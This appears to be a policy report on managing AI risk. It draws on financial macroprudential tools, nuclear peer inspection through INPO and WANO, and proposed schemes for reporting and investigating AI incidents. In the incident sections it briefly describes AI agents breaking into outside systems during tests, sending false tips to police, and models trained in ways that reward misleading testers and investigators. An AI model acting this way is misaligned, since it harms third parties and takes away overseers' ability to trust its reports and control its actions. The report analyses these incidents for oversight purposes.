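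Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them. For example, they suggest that banks may need more capital to withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks and more cash to meet faster withdrawals. But they write that a concentrated AI market and uniform models may require changes beyond the current framework, so their conclusion applies mainly to the resilience of banks and markets. The EU's macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI developers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

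In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti and colleagues also want supervisors to develop their own AI systems where possible. Otherwise supervisors may depend too much on what the industry tells them, as they did with complex derivatives before the 2007–09 crisis.

Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, gave a more urgent warning in a letter to G20 finance ministers published on 31 August 2026. According to the FSB (2026), he called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. He asked governments to prioritize supporting safe release and deployment. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that he observed that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of such models.

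*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey also wanted financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption at several companies at once. That included being able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", or empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models FSB Chair’s letter to G20* (2026). The letter raised a separate financial danger, that a loss at one AI company or large cloud provider could spread because these companies increasingly invest in one another.

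The FSB's practical guidance covers less than the letter. In June it proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI, covering governance, risk management, cybersecurity and suppliers (A&O Shearman, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or design it for frontier AI risks, though some of the practices would help. The FSB had finalised the practices by 12 October, according to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026). A bank that followed all 12 could still face an attack that a developer's release decision had made possible.

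### Could AI make financial crises faster?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that it could. In their mathematical model, each investor chooses to stay in a market or run (sell or withdraw money). Staying costs c, and pays b if there is no crisis. Running costs and pays nothing. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run reaches the system's resilience, θ.

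Investors don't know exactly how resilient the system is or what the others will do. In equilibrium, a crisis happens whenever θ is below a threshold:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Here μ is the share of investors who use AI, and p is the chance that a human investor who tries to run gets out in time. The model assumes that AI investors always get out in time. Suppose c is half of b and p is 0.6. With no AI, the threshold is 0.30, so a crisis happens only if the system is too weak to survive the exit of 30% of investors. If half of the investors use AI, the threshold rises to 0.40, and a system with a resilience of 0.35, which was safe before, is now in danger. Investors who can easily leave do more damage to those who stay, which gives everyone a stronger reason to leave early.

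If AI gives investors more accurate information, they also become more likely to act together, so that either almost nobody runs or almost everyone does. If their systems rely on the same data, a public signal can trigger them all at once. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce small disturbances but make severe crises worse, and suggest a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

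The paper has no data on AI investors, and its formula doesn't include time. The timescale of minutes and hours is inferred from other events, such as the 2010 "flash crash", when simple trading programs contributed to a fall and recovery in US share prices within about half an hour. The assumption that AI investors always escape is also doubtful if everyone uses AI, because not everyone can sell first. But runs have already become faster without much help from AI. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023.

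Danielsson and Uthemann trust existing tools less than the ESRB's advisers do. They fear that AI systems could anticipate trading halts and find ways round them. This is more plausible given China's experience, where human investors anticipated the halt without AI. They propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Investors would have less reason to run if they knew that prices could not fall much further. But they might also take greater risks beforehand, so the loan terms would have to be unattractive enough to discourage this.

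The paper also proposes linking authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms. An authority could ask how each system would respond to an intervention, combine the answers and ask again, much as the Bank of England did with its 50 firms but far faster.

### AI risk has no agreed unit

Macroprudential policy depends heavily on money as a common measure. A loss of $1 billion reduces a bank's capital by $1 billion whether it came from bad loans, fraud or a computer failure. Regulators can therefore compare banks, add up their losses and say how much more capital each one needs. Estimates of losses are often wrong, as they were for mortgage securities before 2008, but regulators can measure the error once the losses occur.

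AI safety has no comparable unit. Nobody can say how many false police tips equal one stolen database, or how much riskier a model becomes when its developer lets it control a web browser. Mehta's proposed score for AI models combines computing power, autonomy and reach, but any formula for adding them would be a matter of judgement. Delta-CoVaR would be even harder to imitate because it needs long records of market prices, and the public record of serious AI agent incidents covers only a few dozen cases.

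Capital measures risk and also covers losses. Some people propose similar buffers for AI developers, which could compensate victims, but money cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

The financial tools that depend least on a unit of measurement should transfer most easily to AI. A regulator could ask 50 companies what they would do if a widely used model became unavailable, and compare their answers, without putting a number on the danger. A register like DORA's could show that 40 hospitals rely on the same model. The regulator would then know where a fault could spread, but not how much protection to require.

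## Why did nuclear operators begin to inspect one another?

American nuclear operators began to inspect one another after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which convinced them that a mistake at any plant could ruin all of them. Unlike bank capital rules, which governments impose, these inspections are run by a body that the companies set up themselves. It works alongside the government regulator and aims for higher standards than the regulator requires.

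### The same fault, 18 months apart

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, and should open only when the pressure is too high. Because it stayed open, cooling water escaped. Steam elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the operators saw a high water level there, thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. They found the fault after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and came to no serious harm.

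On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, this time with the reactor near full power. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators again cut back the emergency water, and the leak went on for over two hours. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

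Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. The President's Commission found that these valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before the accident, and that the company had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The warning "fell between the cracks", and the commission concluded that acting on it could have prevented the accident. An engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to other customers.

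A warning might have been lost at Three Mile Island even if the manufacturer had sent one. The plant gave reports from other plants to analysts with no nuclear background, and the reports could take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. By contrast, TWA's pilots in 1974 would probably have understood a warning about the approach to Dulles. Three Mile Island needed someone to send the warning and someone to check that the plant could use it.

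### How the inspections work

The President's Commission recommended stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known history of INPO, describes how utilities that had largely kept to themselves before the accident united against the threat from their weakest members. They made membership compulsory. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists an ultimatum to join among the reasons it succeeded.

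The fullest public description of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

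The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watched people work and tested operators in a simulator. It then spent a week or two writing its report. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. The visiting engineers also took ideas home.

Each site received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met alone with the 26 chief executives and read out every grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," said an executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), explaining why operators took the grades seriously.

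A poor grade also costs money. The utilities own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and lost production. The insurer can look at the grades and charges better plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight or, more likely, lose its cover. Membership is cheap by comparison. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million per reactor.

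INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, but it reports serious problems at a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which can close the plant.

### Peach Bottom

The most famous test of this system was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and the case established INPO's authority.

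INPO's own record is less flattering. Its president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC. The table follows Pate's letter.

| Date | INPO's finding or action | Events at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Declining performance | Keeps running |
| December 1985 | Grade 5 | Keeps running |
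| October 1986 | Grade 4 | Keeps running |
| 31 March 1987 | None | NRC orders a shutdown |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 | Still shut |
| January 1988 | Tells the board that major changes are needed | Still shut |

The Deepwater Horizon commission says that a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for over a year after receiving one. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, had placed six contract engineers from General Electric in the control room to improve standards. The engineers saw operators asleep and told the company's managers, then told the NRC when nothing changed. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, an NRC staff paper (Stello, 1988), confirms that the NRC's shutdown order followed information the agency received in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* that operators had been sleeping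 on duty for at least five months, and so since around the time of the inspection after which INPO improved the plant's grade.

Pate's account of the sequence of events is more believable than the commission's, because he wrote it within a year and did not claim credit for INPO, though he had every reason to. Peer inspectors had correctly identified weak management, but two years of private criticism did not change it.

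INPO had much more influence after the plant was shut down. When its inspectors presented their findings in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised. Pate told the board that the same managers in new positions were unlikely to change anything, and called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also asked the company to send his report to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. The shutdown lasted about two years and cost the company roughly $250 million, including its share of a record fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

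The lesson also spread quickly this time. Six weeks after the shutdown order, the NRC sent *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) to every reactor operator in the country.

### How much safer did reactors become?

American reactors improved a great deal after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures INPO gave in 2010. In the 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010, a typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced about 91%, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The industry has kept up its performance since, at least by the regulator's measure. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest category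 for 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. All the utilities joined at once, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency equipment after the accident. Automatic shutdowns are a useful warning sign but not a direct measure of safety, and output mainly shows how efficiently a plant runs.

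Electricity deregulation probably explains part of the rise in output. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale markets and earned more by running them more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety also improved at plants that changed hands. Both sold and unsold plants belonged to INPO, so membership alone cannot explain the difference between them. Deregulation explains much less of the fall in automatic shutdowns, because most of that fall came earlier. Peer inspection and stricter rules are more likely causes, but they arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

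Some plants also declined badly under INPO's supervision. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so any plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO could enforce its standards, the plant would have recovered before that point. One of his examples is Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

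The NRC had missed the danger too. It had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspection but let the plant run until February 2002. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the NRC still had no plans to improve how it spotted early signs of declining safety or decided when to shut down a plant. Peer inspection and government regulation can therefore both fail at the same plant, particularly if each relies on what the operator reports.

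### The world association and the limits of peer review

Like the accident at Three Mile Island, the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 followed a warning sign at another plant. In 1983, tests at a Soviet plant in Lithuania had exposed a dangerous flaw in the control rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group reported in 1992 that the designers had told other plants to expect new restrictions on how operators used the rods, but the restrictions never came.

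In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, it sends teams of engineers from other companies to inspect plants and keeps their findings confidential. No world regulator enforces WANO's advice, so if a company ignores it, the outcome depends on the national regulator.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a public scale for nuclear events in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if it removes enough of a plant's protection, as the damaged lid at Davis-Besse did. The American state laws on AI incidents mostly cover harm, so they have no equivalent for such a case. The scale is less useful during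 an emergency, because each country rates its own events, often before it has the facts. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high cut off nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tepco, belonged to WANO. Tepco had prepared the plant for waves of up to 5.7 metres. In 2008 its staff calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research. The company gave the figure to the regulator four days before the tsunami. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and Tepco.

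Before 2011, WANO's peer review teams concentrated on how well people ran a plant and paid much less attention to whether its design could survive a rare disaster. Ellis lists the lessons of Fukushima as lessons about long power cuts, flooding, spent fuel, hydrogen and emergency planning. An inspection of daily operations would not cover most of these. WANO has since added emergency planning and some design questions to its reviews.

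Japan's regulator was also weak. In 2000 an engineer who had worked for General Electric told the Japanese authorities that Tepco had falsified inspection records, and the authorities gave his name to the company. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the NRC checked what the General Electric engineers had told it and closed the plant within weeks.

### Could AI developers do the same?

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted oil companies to create a similar body, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute lobbied against safety rules. But in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. Ellis gives several reasons the nuclear industry was unusual, including a single crisis that affected everyone, little competition and no trade secrets.

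AI developers share the consequences of one another's accidents only in part. After Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors, and the public did not distinguish much between good operators and bad ones. By law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible company's insurance, every reactor owner in the country may have to pay, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. An AI company's accident can also bring new rules for its rivals, as when the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 with demands on the whole industry. But a rival may gain from the accident, because customers can switch to its model, whereas electricity customers in 1979 could not switch to another power station.

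Competition is a bigger obstacle, though not necessarily an insurmountable one. INPO survived deregulation, when many of its members began competing to sell electricity, but by then it was almost 20 years old, and electricity is the same product whoever makes it. AI developers compete through secret training methods, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn a lot in two weeks. Companies might also worry about antitrust law, as oil executives did. Developers could limit peer inspection to less sensitive subjects, such as how they isolate test environments, monitor agents and respond to alerts. Most of the 2026 incidents involved failures in these areas, so a limited inspection could still be useful.

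No American reactor can run without a licence from the NRC, but an AI developer needs no federal licence to train or release a model. INPO's private criticism achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant, and a peer inspectorate for AI would have even less government power behind it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also tried a voluntary programme in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

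Other conditions for peer inspection are more favourable in AI. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, fewer than the 26 utilities that belonged to INPO in 2010, and some already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Their models are similar enough for many lessons from one company to apply to others. An industry-funded body could, like INPO, offer salaries that a government agency can't match. But it would have to visit companies more often than every two years, and it wouldn't cover the thousands of companies that deploy AI unless they joined too.

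Research on AI has paid little attention to this part of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. They cover early attempts to control the atomic bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but the review does not mention INPO. Many of the works discuss an international agency modelled on the IAEA, though most of those also stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium and that governments disagree about the risks of AI.

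Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful even if the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but almost any comparison could meet this standard, since we can learn something even from one that fails. A more demanding use of analogy is to ask which condition made an arrangement work and whether anyone could reproduce it. Ding (2024), a study in the review, does this for nuclear safety cooperation between rival countries. It finds that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. AI developers would face much the same problem with one another.

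Another study in the review, Trout (2024), examines nuclear liability law as a model for AI catastrophes. The rule that makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents may be the easiest part to copy. If a law made each large AI developer help pay for a rival's accident, each would have a financial reason to care how carefully the others worked and to insist on inspecting their work.

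## How should AI incidents be reported and investigated?

The most promising design separates learning from punishment. The law would require companies to report serious harm to a regulator, while near misses and smaller failures would go confidentially to a body that cannot punish anyone. A separate board would investigate the most serious incidents. Several published proposals contain parts of this design. It could still lead to few improvements, as hospitals have collected millions of incident reports and often changed very little in response.

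### What the public databases contain

Two large public collections of AI incidents already exist, and both rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, takes submissions from the public, and its editors decide which to publish. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to scan press reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the monitor's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. That could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more press coverage.

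*When it comes to AI incidents* cites a typical entry in the AI Incident Database, in which a traffic camera misread the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and UK officials fined someone else. A press story can establish that much, but it will rarely give the software version or explain which check should have caught the mistake. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that independent databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat, and that civil society groups contribute more than companies do. The databases also omit most near misses, since journalists seldom hear of them.

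The OECD has also published a common reporting framework that lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it. But *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that the framework lacks information that security teams need. The article separates accidental failures from security incidents, in which an attacker deliberately causes harm. The Hugging Face intrusion fits neither category well, because it was a break-in that no person had intended.

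### Four proposals

The technology industry has its own plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment in August. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, belong to the coalition behind it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST. Bommasani and colleagues set out principles for California in 2025. In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the state and European laws.

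| | SAFE | Croxton and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorised access to outside systems, breaches of confidential information, certain near misses | Anything that caused harm or plausibly could | A narrow set of harms at first | What the laws cover now, plus near misses and events in training and tests |
| Who reports | Member organisations | Anyone, voluntarily | Developers by law, users voluntarily | Developers by law |
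| Who receives it | A neutral industry body | NIST | A government agency, which alerts specialist regulators | The authorities named in each law |
| Protection | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, and a ban on retaliation against employees | Confidentiality for trade secrets, perhaps a safe harbour | A trial of safe harbours |
| Afterwards | Members describe their repairs within 90 days | Staff follow up credible threats | Regulators use their existing powers | Independent investigation of serious cases, and checks on repairs |

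### What should trigger a report?

Bommasani and colleagues would start with narrow reporting criteria and widen them after reviewing the first reports, because overly broad schemes in other fields have hidden the important cases. The argument for including near misses is that they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only disasters would miss over 99% of the warnings.

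Reporting rules also need precise wording. Some US states exempted stolen encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. SAFE's draft closes a similar loophole in advance. Members would have to report an agent that enters an outside system without permission, regardless of intent, so a company could not withhold a report because its model had treated the system as a simulation.

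Proposals disagree most about whether to cover incidents that occur during tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but would exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which apparently prompted the bill. The bill might not cover that intrusion, because it began inside such a test. An earlier academic design, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), also covers only incidents after deployment.

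Some exemption for testing is reasonable, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. A law could exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require reports of behaviour that escapes it or nearly does.

### Who should have to report?

Evidence about an AI failure may lie with the developer, the deployer, a software supplier or the victim. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticide poisoning, which American authorities track through farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain. They would also decide which systems to cover by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, whereas New York's law now uses the cost and computing power of training the model. More reporters will send more duplicates and ordinary product complaints, and a small deployer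 may have nobody to fill in a long form. Croxton and colleagues would therefore require very little detail but accept as much as a reporter wants to give.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and an easy way for the public to report incidents. The evidence supports making some reports compulsory. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database because the law requires them to. They also cite a finding that identity-theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general.

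A voluntary reporting scheme can fail even if it copies a successful one. The US railway regulator modelled its confidential reporting system on aviation's, and NASA ran both, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Making reporting mandatory doesn't guarantee reports either, and Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

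### Who should receive the reports?

A regulator can act on an incident report, but people may be afraid to submit one. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems succeed at both learning and punishment, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They conclude that governments may need a separate system for each.

SAFE's reports would go to an industry body. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects to this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once reported himself to NASA after entering controlled airspace without clearance, and he trusted the agency partly because it was public and had no commercial stake. Under SAFE's draft, governments would take part only as observers. Accascina wants public-interest bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents from the start, since the categories will be hard to change after a trial phase.

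The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Industry can also move fast, and the draft appeared a week after the coalition formed. But companies benefit from definitions that make their products look safe, and outsiders would find it easier to challenge those definitions if they took part from the start.

Accascina also proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons from them by default. Exceptions would be narrow and temporary, and the company involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. Croxton and colleagues would reward contributors with earlier or fuller access to the data. That would encourage companies to join, but a small firm outside the scheme might keep making a mistake that members already understood. Limiting the head start to a few days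 would probably keep much of the incentive and do outsiders less harm.

Requiring reports to too many agencies also causes problems. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, which makes the data hard to combine, according to Wei and Heim. AI reporting could fragment in the same way as more states pass laws. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would originally have barred states from imposing new incident reporting duties. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Under either version, a single form that one office forwards to every authority would remove much of the duplication.

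The organization that receives incident reports also needs enough staff to read them. Croxton and colleagues put the cost of their hub at $10–25 million a year. If it received about 106,000 reports a year, as NASA's aviation system did in 2023, a $25 million budget would allow about $236 per report, enough for a few hours of an analyst's time. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting to CISA would cost billions of dollars over ten years.

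### Deadlines and evidence

An early report lets others protect themselves, but it is more likely to be wrong. SAFE would therefore ask for reports in stages. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, file a confidential report within four business days and publish the known facts within 30 days where appropriate. Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. Staged reporting would have suited Anthropic's intrusions, since the company changed its account of its models' reasoning between July and September. Companies must be free to correct an honest first report without penalty, or they will delay reporting until their lawyers are certain of the facts.

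SAFE members would also preserve the agent's instructions, a record of its steps, and the permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that he thinks of the harness, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, as a flight recorder. Such a record is more reliable than asking the agent what happened. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

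Unlike a flight recorder, these logs may contain customers' private data and working passwords, so keeping them for years creates a target for thieves. A rule might require companies to keep every agent's records for a few weeks, and longer only after an alert. Wei and Heim note that without a rule, companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to keep less. GovAI therefore wants laws to specify what developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Without them, an investigator may not know whose logs to request.

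### Why did hospitals learn so little from so many reports?

Health care provides the strongest evidence against relying on reports. The National Health Service in England and Wales opened a national reporting system in 2003, which eventually received about two million reports a year. Yet when Sari and colleagues (2007) checked 1,006 admissions at one English hospital, they found that staff had reported only about 17% of the safety incidents. They also found that patients were harmed in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system had captured six of these.

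Hospital incident reports often led to no change. For a 2012 study, the US health department's inspector general examined 293 cases of harm to hospital patients. Staff had reported 40 of them, the hospitals investigated 28, and five led to a change in policy or practice. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies in 2015 and found some changes to clinical procedures, but little evidence that patients did better as a result.

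One reason is that staff didn't recognise what they should report. In the inspector general's study, they did not regard 61% of the harmful events as reportable. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in aviation and health care, argued in 2016 that hospitals had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but neglected the investigations that should follow. Managers also mistook the number of reports for a measure of safety.

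Hospital reporting may still have prevented some deaths, since a warning about two drugs with similar labels can save a patient without noticeably changing the national figures. But the results suggest that an AI scheme should spend more on analysing reports and checking fixes than on attracting as many reports as possible. Unlike hospitals, AI companies can also search their agents' records for events that nobody reported, as Anthropic did in July.

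### The dispute over safe harbour

A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident candidly. Suppose a developer expects a report to cost it $2 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent and someone else discovers the incident, it will lose $20 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, silence costs $1 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money won't report. It would report if the chance of discovery rose above 10%, or if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting below $1 million.

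A safe harbour is therefore more useful when outsiders can find incidents themselves. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article in CircleID, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without its pilot's help, whereas an AI oversight body that depends on volunteers has no similar leverage. He also doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's disclosures. Accascina conceded the point but thought SAFE would at least create a common record.

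SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Its organisers expect companies to take part because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But companies risk little by supporting a draft, and members may be less willing to take part when they have something embarrassing to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US policy institute IAPS, goes further than SAFE. It would protect companies from liability arising from taking part, and it suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

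A safe harbour can protect quite different things, and some of them cost victims much more than others.

| What the law does | Benefit to the company | Cost to an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the company's name secret | Less bad publicity | May not learn whom to sue, unless the company must notify victims |
| Keeps the report out of court | A candid report cannot become evidence | Loses the report but can still demand the original records |
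| Waives fines | A smaller penalty | No direct loss, though companies may take less care |
| Bars lawsuits over the harm | No damages to pay | Loses compensation |

Keeping the report out of court is the easiest of these protections to defend. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 protects reports to CISA in this way. A plaintiff cannot use the report, but can still obtain records that the company did not create solely for it. A bar on lawsuits is much harder to justify, because if an AI agent destroys a small firm's accounts, the firm needs compensation even if the developer was honest afterwards.

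Lawyers might still use a public database to find cases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit proposing a national database, replied that a company can show it acted reasonably if it took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements. Both could be right, because the same record would help a company that acted on a warning and hurt one that ignored it.

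How much a safe harbour would achieve depends on why people don't report incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. But legal protection would not have helped with the 61% of harmful events that hospital staff didn't consider reportable. The trial that GovAI suggests would be a sensible way to find out how far fear stops AI companies from reporting. Its terms could exclude deliberate or repeated violations and require companies to notify victims before receiving any protection.

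### Voluntary inquiries or a standing board?

METR and Redwood Research published their analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion about six weeks after the attack, far sooner than most official accident reports. GovAI finds that voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. OpenAI had limited the METR and Redwood investigation to one week. A company can also decline to invite outside investigators.

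Two bills in Congress would each create a permanent investigative board that is not a regulator. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up an independent board of five members with the power to demand evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would publish its findings and run an anonymised system for reporting near misses. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two members of the House introduced on 18 November 2026, would put a board inside CISA. That board could open an investigation only by majority vote and could not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

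The United States has already tried a board without independence. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, set up a Cyber Safety Review Board that could not compel anyone to give evidence. The board still produced a blunt report in April 2024 that blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by the company. In January 2025, the department dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A board created by Congress would be harder to dismiss, but one inside CISA would still depend on the same department for staff and money.

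A standing board has disadvantages too. It would compete with AI companies for a small number of experts, and many of the people it could hire would have worked for the companies it investigates. Both bills also focus mainly on cybersecurity, so they might not cover an agent that sends a false tip to the police. CSET proposes an investigation agency specifically for AI.

Voluntary inquiries could continue alongside the board, publishing first findings while the board gathered evidence from other companies. After Anthropic's intrusions, for example, a board could have asked the contractor's other clients whether their test environments had the same fault.

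### Who checks the repair?

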